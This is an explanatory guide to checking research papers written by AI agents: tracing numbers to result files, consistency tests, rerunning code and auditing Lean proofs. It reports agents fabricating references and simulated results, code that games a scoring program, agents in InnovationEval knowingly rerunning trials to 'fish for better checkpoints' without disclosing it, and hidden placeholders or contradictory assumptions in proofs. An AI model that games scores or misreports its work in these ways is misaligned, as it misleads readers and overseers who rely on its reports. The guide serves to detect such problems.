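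A results folder can contain thousands of values, so a reported number often matches one of them by chance. Suppose a folder holds 2,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a random three-decimal number in that range matches at least one of them is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested real folders by changing the last digit of reported numbers, and 88% of the wrong numbers still matched a value in the folder.

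Their own program, the strict one from the section on sorting claims, also checks whether the match is about the right thing. It works in five steps:

1. It extracts a number from the paper with the words around it. If the number is in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to that number. It ignores the agent's notes and drafts, since writing a number down doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
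3. It scores each match by how many words the paper's text shares with the label in the file.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

If *C* is the set of informative words around the number and *E* is the set of words in the file's label, the score is

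|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

The numerator counts the words that the claim and the label share, and the denominator penalises long labels, which would otherwise overlap with almost anything. For example, the claim that closing schools lowered the peak of infections by 23% has five informative words (closing, schools, lowered, peak and infections). A file label reading "schools closed peak reduction" has four words and shares two of them, so the score is 2/√(7 × 5), or about 0.34. A timer reading 23 seconds would share no words and score 0. The method is crude, because a value labelled "schools open peak reduction" would also score 0.34, although it describes the opposite situation.

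In one benchmark paper, the program certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits because it found 0.87487 under a label containing the words "entropy" and "bits". In another, the number 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, and the program didn't certify the number. The person labelling the numbers had also marked it as misattributed.

The word score and the decoys reduce different errors. The word score alone raised the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys did not improve that figure, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

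### What the program would find in 100 numbers

Suppose a paper like those in the benchmark reports 100 results. Based on the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues held back for the final test, the program would certify about 23 of the results, and about 21 of those would be traceable. About 44 of the 77 uncertified results would also be traceable, so someone who treated "not verified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right. In the development sample, the traceable share of uncertified results was even higher, at 72%.

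The program often misses good numbers for mundane reasons. A sentence may report several results at once, so its words overlap less with any one label. Some files contain grids of similar values with similar labels, so a decoy matches just as well. The program also sometimes picks a vaguely labelled log line over the correct entry.

A paper can also have reliable headline numbers and poorly documented details. GPT-6 Astra, as judge, rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Only two or three of the items the judge had for each paper were about numbers, so it may have looked mostly at the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues haven't confirmed this explanation, but the possibility is a good reason to check some of the less prominent numbers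 too.

### Tracing a number by hand

A reader with access to the files can do this check without special software. The best number to start with is the one the conclusion depends on, such as the 23% in the epidemic paper.

1. Write down exactly what the number means. Here it might be "the average reduction in the peak number of infections over ten runs, compared with keeping schools open".
2. Search the result files for the number in every form it could take, including 0.23, 23.0 and unrounded values such as 0.2298. *VeriLoop* (2026), a program that automates this search, also converts between fractions and percentages and keeps track of minus signs. List all the matches, because the first one may be a coincidence.
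3. If nothing matches, look for the values behind the number. An agent may have calculated a percentage from two peaks without saving the answer.
4. Open the script and settings that produced the file, and compare them with the paper. The dataset, the metric, the seed and the model all have to match. If the paper reports an average, check that the file contains the average and that every run went into it.
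5. Redo the final calculation. This catches mistakes such as confusing a percentage with a difference in percentage points.

Suppose the files give an average peak of 12,000 infections with schools open. The ten runs with schools closed averaged 10,080, which is 16% lower, but the paper reports an average reduction of 23%. That figure comes from a single run, seed 4, which peaked at 9,240. A reader who only searched the files for the value would find it and not notice that it isn't the average.

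The agent may have chosen that run because it looked best, which would be selective reporting, covered in the next section. Whatever the reason, the correct figure is 16%, and any conclusion that depends on the full 23% is unsupported.

If a reader can't trace a number, they should ask the author which file and run it came from. This is easier to answer than a general question about whether the results are correct, and it gives an author who checked the numbers a chance to show it.

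### Programs that recompute the numbers

Other programs do more than match labels. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent extract every numerical result and figure label from a paper, compare them with the code and logs, and run the code if the comparison was inconclusive. Of the 6,978 claims in 144 agent-written papers, the agent confirmed half, could not verify 29%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

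Chen and colleagues use "fabricated", misleadingly, for any mismatch between the paper and the code, data or results, whether deliberate or not. Most of the mismatches were in the experiments. Often the code used made-up or simulated values in place of part of the experiment described in the paper. In one conference paper, a success rate of 85.5% came from a script that started with 0.85 and added random noise. A reader could have traced that number to the log and still been misled, so it is important to read the script as well.

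Experts checked 144 of the problems the program found in 30 papers and confirmed 142. They did not look for problems it had missed, so the true rate could be higher than 21.2%. The rate also varies so much between systems that the average is of little use for judging a paper from any one of them. More than half of the claims from MLR-Agent, released in 2025, were fabricated in this sense, compared with 0.4% from FARS, a newer system.

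Recomputing numbers is easier if the agent records how it got them. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), the agent has to write a few lines of code, called a recipe, for every number it adds to a paper. The recipe calculates the number from the raw data. Each time the agent edits the paper, a program runs the recipe and checks that the result rounds to the number on the page. The recipe must not contain the number itself or read from a file that the agent created during the writing session.

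To test this, Nguyen and Bagci took a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added to or changed in papers while revising them, and recomputed 122 by hand. Sixteen were wrong. In one case, an agent had reported a difference of 48 episodes out of 200 as 48 percentage points instead of 24. Rerunning the recipes caught 14 of the 16 errors, while a program that compared the numbers with stored values caught only 3. Rerunning the recipes also flagged 27 correct numbers, so a flagged number needs to be checked before it is treated as wrong.

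For both of the errors that got through, the recipe computed a slightly different quantity from the one the paper claimed. For example, one paper claimed 14 data series and its recipe correctly counted 14, but two were variants of others, so only 12 were distinct. A separate agent that audited the finished papers caught 12 of the 16 errors, including the two that the recipes missed. The two methods work well together because they miss different errors.

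A checking tool does little good if nobody runs it. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 drafts and had an agent revise them. Without a check, about 3.1 errors per paper remained. Telling the agent that it could run the check barely helped, leaving 3.0. When the check ran automatically after every edit, no errors remained. The conditions favoured the check, since every planted error was in a number with a correct recipe. But the result suggests that readers should ask whether a check ran on the final version of a paper, not just whether one was available.

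Correct numbers don't guarantee correct conclusions either. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system that uses these recipes in a longer writing process. Two people audited five finished papers by hand, two from this system and three from a single agent. They found few wrong numbers but several conclusions broader than the evidence. For instance, a study that tested only logistic regression might draw a conclusion about linear classifiers in general. After tracing a number, a reader should check that the sentence around it doesn't go beyond what the experiment tested.

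### Papers without logs

Many papers don't come with enough files to trace their numbers this way. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 sets of files from automated research agents and set aside 92 as impossible to verify, mostly because a dataset or trained model was missing. It did not count those papers as inconsistent. Likewise, a number whose source a reader can't find may still be correct, but the reader has to take someone's word for it.

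Arithmetic can still expose some errors. The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers introduced in 2017, checks whether a reported average is possible. Suppose 28 people report how many others they met yesterday, and a paper gives the average as 3.47. Each answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too. An average of 3.47 implies a total of about 97.16, and the nearest whole numbers give

97/28 = 3.46 and 98/28 = 3.50

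No set of 28 whole numbers can have an average that rounds to 3.47, so either the average or the number of people is wrong. The cause may be innocent. For example, nine people may have skipped the question, leaving an average over the other 19, and 66/19 rounds to 3.47.

The test works best on small samples. With 28 people, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal averages can occur, so a random wrong number has a 72% chance of failing. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test can't detect any errors. It also doesn't work for measurements such as weight or temperature, which need not be whole numbers.

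The same reasoning applies to percentages, which makes it useful for machine-learning papers. One of the two errors that the recipes missed was a rate of 19.6% on a set of 446 items. The correct count was 88, which gives 19.7%, and 87 would give 19.5%, so no whole number of items gives 19.6%. If the paper stated the size of the set, a reader with a calculator could have found the mistake.

Statcheck, a program for psychology papers, applies a similar idea to statistical tests. Papers often report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a *p*-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the third. A *t*-statistic of 2.05 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.05, so a paper that reports 0.01 has at least one of the three numbers wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite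 a study that ran statcheck on about 250,000 *p*-values and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. Those papers were published between 1985 and 2013, so the inconsistencies predate AI agents.

Both tests can show only that numbers are inconsistent with each other. A misattributed number usually passes because it is a real result from a different experiment. An agent that copies a whole line of output from the wrong test will also copy a *p*-value that matches its *t*-statistic. Chen and colleagues found 206 claims where the reported result was wrong, and only about six were mathematically impossible. In 86% of cases, the number contradicted a stored log or result file, and a reader without the files could not have seen the contradiction.

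Another approach is to look for signs that a language model made up an entire table. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) does this from the table alone. Its main test set consists of tables that GPT-4o invented, and newer models may leave different signs. It is also unsuited to finding misattributed numbers, since an agent can fill a table with real values and still put one in the wrong row.

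## Rerunning the code and looking for selected results

A number can match its log perfectly and still come from a broken experiment or a lucky run. If the authors have released their code, readers can look for both problems. Code can answer five questions, each of which usually takes more work than the one before:

1. Does it exist?
2. Does it run on a computer other than the author's?
3. Does it give the reported score?
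4. Does it do what the method section describes?
5. Does it solve the stated problem, or does it exploit the way the score is calculated?

By Ding and colleagues' count, 83% of research systems release code, but that answers only the first question. A "yes" to one question is weak evidence of a "yes" to the next, and some papers pass the first three and fail the last two.

### The ScientistOne audit

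In May 2026, Meng and colleagues published ScientistOne along with the largest audit that covers most of these questions. Five systems each wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as scheduling database transactions, for 75 papers in total. All five ran on the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences between them come mainly from how each pipeline is built.

Meng and colleagues made four checks, based on the claim types described earlier. They ran each solution through the official scoring program five times and accepted the paper's score if it was within 1% or three standard deviations, whichever was larger. They left out one problem because its score depends on hardware speed, which leaves 12 papers per system. They looked up every reference. For the other two checks, they had a language model read the code several times and took the majority verdict on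 whether the code broke the rules of the task and whether the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code.

| System | Score reproduced | Broke the task's rules | Fabricated references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 (42%) | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 (2%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
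| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 (92%) | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 (21%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 (75%) | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 (9%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 (93%) |

No system is bad at everything. DeepScientist's scores nearly always reproduced, yet it fabricated a fifth of its references and usually misdescribed its method.

Some of the scores that the auditors could not reproduce may still have been genuine. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were missing when the auditors ran the programs on their own. In two papers by The AI Scientist v2, a setting on the auditors' computer switched off a tuning step, which in one case lowered the score from 26.26 to 22.34. Readers whose rerun fails should look for a missing file or a different setting, and ask the author, before they conclude that the result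 is false.

Four other failures by The AI Scientist v2 are more serious. The component that wrote the paper had access to scores from several stages of the research, and it reported one from a different version of the code than the one submitted. In one case the submitted code scored 22.79 and the paper reported 25.39. One of the four papers reported a score that was too low, so the errors didn't always make the results look better.

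ScientistOne did best or tied for best on all four checks, but its developers also designed the audit. They built the system to the same standard, so a good result was likely. The other systems had to be adapted to the tasks. The AI Scientist v2 was built to train machine-learning models and at first tried to do that here. Even the rewritten instructions suited it badly. Meng and colleagues blame this mismatch for most of its rule-breaking and advise against comparing its results in the second and fourth columns with those of other systems.

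The samples are also small, so chance could easily explain the gap between 14 and 12 matching papers. A system that fails a fifth of its checks would pass 12 in a row about 7% of the time. People confirmed the failures in the first three columns, but nobody searched systematically for failures that the checks had missed, so the true failure rates are probably higher.

### Code that does something else

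One AutoResearchClaw paper in the audit introduces a scheduling method called STAR. According to the paper, STAR encodes conflicts between transactions as strings of bits, estimates costs with a quick approximation and spaces out the transactions most likely to clash. The code instead uses ordinary sets, runs the full simulator every time and groups other transactions together. Yet the paper's score of 3,311 is within about 3% of the auditors' average of 3,214, so a reader who only reran the code would have found little wrong.

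AutoResearchClaw wrote its code and its papers in separate phases, and the writing component had no information about how the program worked. ScientistOne checks its descriptions against the code, but one of its papers still described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

A wrong description matters most to someone who wants to build on the method. A reader can check the description by finding in the code the two or three features that the paper credits for its success, then switching them off one at a time and rerunning it. If switching off a feature doesn't change the score, that feature either never ran or isn't the reason for the result.

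### Code that exploits the score

A scoring program measures only part of what its designers want, so an agent may raise the score without doing what they want. This happened in the audit's data-table task, the one where AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1.5 million. A solution from DeepScientist sorted the columns differently in different blocks of rows, then put the original column names back. This left values under the wrong headings and ruined the table. The scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check that each value had stayed in its column, so it gave the solution 0.697, and the paper passed the score check.

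The same exploit appeared in one solution each from AI-Researcher and ScientistOne. The table counts only AI-Researcher's as a violation, because just two of the five model verdicts flagged DeepScientist's code and one flagged ScientistOne's. Meng and colleagues themselves report that ScientistOne's code contains the exploit, so its clean record on this check makes it look better than it should.

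Readers can look for such exploits without understanding the whole program by working out what a useful answer must preserve and testing that directly. Here, comparing a few rows before and after would have revealed a name in the wrong column. It also helps to find out whether the agent could read or change the scoring program, and to be suspicious of code that imports it.

### The best of many runs

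Code that works as described can still give a misleading result if the authors ran it many times and reported only the best run, without saying how many runs there were. This is called selective reporting, and agents make it easy because they can run experiments all night.

Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.5 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of *n* runs will on average beat the method's true mean by *c*ₙ × *σ*, where *c*ₙ depends only on *n*. For ten runs *c*ₙ is 1.54, so the best run will on average score about 0.77 points above the true mean.

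| Runs | *c*ₙ | Average exaggeration if *σ* = 0.5 | Chance that the best run beats one run of an equally good baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 points | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points | 91% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.02 points | 97% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points | 99% |

The last column is *n*/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 runs is equally likely to be the best. If a useless method is run ten times and the baseline once, the method's best run will therefore beat the baseline ten times out of eleven.

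The epidemic paper's 23% was 7 points above its ten-run average of 16%. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, choosing the best of ten would exaggerate the result by about that much (1.54 × 4.5 ≈ 7).

Picking the best run separately for each dataset exaggerates results more than picking one run for all of them. If an agent tests ten runs on four datasets and picks the run with the best average, the noise partly cancels out and the exaggeration in the first example falls from 0.77 points to about 0.38. If it picks the best run for each dataset and then averages those scores, the exaggeration stays at 0.77 points.

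Selection can also reverse a comparison. An AI reviewer rated the papers in Meng and colleagues' audit out of 10. DeepScientist's papers averaged 2.5 and AI-Researcher's averaged 3.4. Counting only DeepScientist's best paper on each problem would raise its average to 3.6 and make it seem the better system. The same selection raises ScientistOne's average from 4.5 to 6.6. Meng and colleagues report both averages, so they don't mislead readers.

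An agent may also select lucky results without realising it. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) includes an agent's notes on trying to improve a model's ability to follow instructions. The original model scored 0.473 on the full test of 541 prompts. One of the agent's versions scored 0.52 on a sample of 50 prompts, but the standard error for a sample of that size is √(0.47 × 0.53/50), or about 0.07, which is larger than the apparent gain. On the full test, where the standard error is 0.02, every new version scored lower than the original.

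An agent's statement that a change helped is weak evidence that it did. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments in which agents tried to train a model faster, and found that only 16% of the results the agents read as improvements beat their best so far. Later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. In 150 chip-design experiments, 29% of the supposed improvements were real, and 20% of the results the agents read as no improvement were actually improvements.

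### InnovationEval

Agents sometimes exploit noise knowingly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, but no internet access, and asked them for a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

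When the agents made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, the worse of the two kinds of selection described above. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol left them out of its own.

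Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection. Fable 5's method did not help. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At similar running times, the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15%. Owen and Bye could tell because they had the transcripts and the runs. Someone with only Sol's write-up would have seen a detailed account of a method that seemed to work.

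These early results show that a capable agent may recognise a misleading practice, use it anyway and not disclose it in the paper. They come from a single task, so we can't tell from them how often agents do this.

### Selection built into the system

A system's design can also cause it to select misleading results. Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. They train a model on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and measure the chosen version on the third (the test set). If test scores influence the choice, the final score partly reflects luck.

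Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two research systems ignored test scores when choosing among experiments. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that it could not have been in the systems' training data, and collected sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the other scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist v2 went from never picking the experiment with the worst training and validation scores to picking it 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

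Luo and colleagues also gave the systems data with 20% or 30% of the test examples deliberately mislabelled. No honest method should score much above 80% or 70% on such data. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always mention this. A score higher than the data allow is a good reason to check which examples the authors used.

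Testing on easy datasets can also make a method look better than it is. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best known score on each dataset, the share of datasets it chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels rose from 18% to 47%. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system chose measures because they made its results look better, though the order in which the instructions listed the measures affected the choice.

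Readers could hardly have detected any of this from the papers. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find four kinds of fault, some of which they had planted. The model was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. For selection by test score, a flag based on the paper alone multiplies the odds of a problem by about 1.3, and a flag based on all the files by about 2.5. Newer models would probably do better, but they still can't find a discarded run in a paper that doesn't mention it.

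Both systems are from 2025 and ran on older models, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But a newer model alone doesn't remove the weakness. In Meng and colleagues' audit, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores from the wrong experiments even when running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What to ask for

Five questions to the author cover most of the ways that selection can inflate a result.

- How many attempts were there? The count should include crashed and abandoned runs, and runs by other agents working on the same problem.
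- Which seeds did the agent use, and what did each one score? With the full list, a reader can calculate the average and the spread.
- What was the rule for choosing the reported result, and who set it? A rule such as "the highest validation score", dated before the runs, is much better than a choice made afterwards.
- Who tuned the baseline? If the new method got 100 attempts, the baseline should get about as many, from someone who wants it to do well.
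- How did the final version do on untouched data, meaning data that played no part in choosing it? Such data lose their value if the agent sees the score and goes back to improve the method.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, shows why the last question matters. It tuned the agents' work on data from one year and tested it on data from a later year to measure how much the first year's results had overstated each gain. According to the paper, a few runs are enough to pick a good piece of work if someone first removes the runs that break the rules, but ranking two set-ups reliably takes tens of runs.

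The standard formula for sample size gives similar numbers. Each method needs about 16*σ*²/*δ*² runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation *σ* of 0.5 points, detecting a gain of 0.5 points takes 16 runs of each method, and a gain of 0.25 takes about 63. A paper that claims a gain of 0.25 from three runs therefore offers weak evidence, even if it reports all three.

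If the author doesn't answer, readers with the code can run the chosen version on several new seeds. Any luck in the original score won't carry over to the new runs, so their average is a fair estimate of how well that version performs on the same data.

### Asking an agent to reproduce the paper

A reader can have an AI agent do much of this work. The agent can rerun the released code to test whether it gives the reported score, or write new code from the paper's description to test whether the described method gives that score. The second test would have exposed the problem with STAR.

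Writing new code is much harder, and InnovationEval suggests that current agents can't reliably do it for demanding machine-learning papers. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and also tested newer models that seemed to have memorised it. None matched the original score. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by building on a partial version of SDPO that it did not credit. Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing SDPO after several bad results. The task asked for a new technique, so it only partly tested reproduction, but an agent's failure to reproduce a paper like this is weak evidence against the paper.

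The cost of rerunning an experiment depends mostly on how much computing the original needed. The first InnovationEval runs used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Checking a saved solution with an existing scoring program, as Meng and colleagues did, avoids repeating the search that found it. It is sensible to rescore the saved result first, then repeat one full run, and pay for many runs only if the decision that depends on the result justifies the cost.

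An agent that reruns a paper's code should not know the reported score. Otherwise it can keep changing settings until it gets a match, which is also selective reporting. It should start from a clean copy of the files, record every change it makes and report every run, including failed ones. A person should then read the list of changes, because an agent that replaces a missing dataset with an invented one has not reproduced the result.

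Even a rerun that reproduces every result doesn't test the design of the experiment, because it repeats any mistakes in that design. A program that tests a model on easier data will give the same inflated score every time. The epidemic simulation could produce its 16% on any computer and still assume contact rates that no real city has. To judge the design, someone who knows the subject has to ask whether the comparison is fair, whether the data suit the question and what else could explain the result.

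Agents can get everything right except the design. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering well but made little scientific progress, and the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

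## Checking a proof

A theorem rests on an argument rather than an experiment, and a computer can check that argument if someone writes it out in enough detail. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls a proof formal if a computer has checked it all the way down to the foundations of mathematics. Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Formalising and checking OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Many agent-written mathematics papers now come with a claim that a computer has checked the proof, and readers need to know what that claim covers.

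### How Lean checks a proof

Most of these proofs are in Lean, which overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces with a tiny theorem:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

The formal statement, meaning the theorem as written in Lean, is the `2 = 2` between the colon and the `:=`. The proof comes after `by`, but here it is only `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, which proves that a thing equals itself, completes the proof.

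Longer proofs use commands that search for the steps, and agents can write thousands of lines of these commands. Lean turns them into a detailed proof, which the kernel checks step by step. Proofs can use Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions that human experts have reviewed.

The kernel's approval covers only what it was given. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask before relying on Lean code, especially code written by AI. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, summarise the same criteria:

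1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement, with no extra assumptions?
4. Do independent kernels accept the proof?

### Does the formal statement match the paper's?

Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3,

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

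The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because Lean accepts any well-formed statement, even a false one. The correct version requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive.

This mistake would show up when somebody tried to prove the statement, because a working kernel rejects any proof of a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Mickus and Petkevičius illustrate this with the inequality √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2, which holds for all numbers *a* and *b* that are at least 0. If an agent changes the condition to "at least 1", the Lean proof can be correct but not cover cases such as *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2.

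The order of the words can matter as much as the conditions. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, found a formal statement in which the constant came after the set and the number it applied to, and so could vary with them, although the paper required a single constant for all of them. This is like the difference between "there is a height that nobody exceeds" and "for each person, there is a height that they do not exceed", which is true however tall people are.

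Lean also gives values to some expressions that are undefined in ordinary mathematics. For example, it defines *x*/0 as 0. In one session that Mickus and Petkevičius recorded, an agent wrote 12^(1/7) for the seventh root of 12, which is about 1.43. Lean treated 1/7 as division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0, so the whole expression evaluated to 1.

A definition can even contain the result the theorem is supposed to prove. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents formalised a hundred-page proof in quantum complexity theory. Part of the proof shows that a certain sum equals a matrix expression. An early Lean draft defined the sum as that expression, so the equality was true by definition and the actual proof of it was missing.

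Readers have to check the statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on down to a library they trust. They can skip most of the rest, because even a strange intermediate lemma does no harm if the proof assistant's kernel has accepted its proof.

Even checking only the statement and its definitions can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of all 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is decent evidence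 against some mistakes, because if a bad definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof should exist. But if a definition were too broad and included groups that don't belong, the theorem could still be true but weaker than intended.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because Mathlib already had a definition of it, called `RiemannHypothesis`. Levent Alpöge released a proof of about 17.4 million lines, developed with Claude, in November 2026. People could confirm that the proof's statement matched Mathlib's definition without reading the rest of the proof. Readers should look for an existing statement like this before they try to judge a new one.

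Language models can help with the comparison, but different models make different errors. Venturim and colleagues had two models compare Lean code with 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems from three papers. When Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled an item fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made this error, but it recognised only 52.4% of the fully formalised items because it counted harmless differences, such as a rounded threshold, as mismatches. These rates are rough because only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised. Still, a strict model is the better choice, since a false alarm wastes some of the reader's time, while a missed mismatch could lead them to accept a theorem that hasn't been proved.

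Someone who can't read Lean can ask a model that hasn't seen the paper to translate the formal statement into English, then compare the translation with the theorem as stated in the paper. The translation could contain mistakes, so for an important theorem it is worth asking a mathematician who knows Lean.

### Lean code in OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's October release shows why the first question should come before the others. According to Buzzard, 290 of its theorems come with Lean code, but for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalisations were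 unfinished on the day of release.

Buzzard also writes that around 45% of the 722 papers have some Lean code. That would be about 325 papers, but 290 is only 40% of 722. The two figures probably count different things, because the repository groups related papers into families and one formal theorem may apply to several papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside guide to part of the release, lists 103 families containing 188 papers, and its "Lean" badge applies to a whole family rather than a single paper. OpenAI has also revised the files since the release, so counts made on different dates may differ. Leech and colleagues' figure of 42% falls between the two.

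Without the 38, there are 252 theorems whose code at least states the main result. They cover 35% of the 722 papers if each belongs to one paper, and perhaps 39% if some belong to several. So more than half of the papers have no Lean proof of their main theorem, and a reader can't tell from a badge or folder whether a particular paper has one. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that people had still not answered all four questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to think that any would fail.

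Counts of proved theorems can mislead in the same way. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten linked projects that aim to multiply large integers faster than the best known methods. Five were marked as proved, but two of those covered only fixed numbers or finite tables instead of the general claim. In a separate session, an agent proved 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none brought the project closer to its open target.

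### Does the code compile?

Compiling means having Lean process all the code and check the proofs in it. Readers should do this in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles and could in theory delete files.

Short proofs are easy to compile, but the largest ones require equipment that few readers own. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A reader without such a machine can look for a report from someone outside the company who has compiled the code.

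A Lean proof can compile while incomplete, because Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` with a warning rather than an error. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished Lean proofs, therefore checks separately that a submitted proof no longer contains the placeholder.

### Does it prove exactly that, with no extra assumptions?

A placeholder may be hidden in a lemma that the main theorem uses, possibly in a different file. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, finds it by listing every axiom the proof depends on. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An ordinary Lean proof uses at most three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard and harmless. If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. In older versions of Lean, `Lean.trustCompiler` means the proof relies on a calculation the kernel did not check.

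Any other name refers to an axiom that someone added. Adding an axiom can be legitimate, for example if the proof uses a famous published theorem that would take years to formalise. But Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, warned that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". A reader should treat the result as conditional on the added axiom and check the axiom as carefully as the theorem.

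A theorem's statement can also contain assumptions that `#print axioms` will not report. In Lu and colleagues' project, a lemma was supposed to construct a mathematical object, but an early version assumed that the object existed. On 29 April 2026, the project had only one visible `sorry`, but 114 of its 283 target statements were unfinished. After the agents restored the correct statements in May, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose to ten before falling to zero. A low placeholder count is therefore poor evidence that a proof is nearly complete.

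Anything follows from contradictory assumptions. If a theorem assumes that a number is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof that the number equals 7. Rute mentions placing contradictory assumptions before a theorem as a simple way for an AI to make a proof look believable. A reader can guard against this by finding one example that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions.

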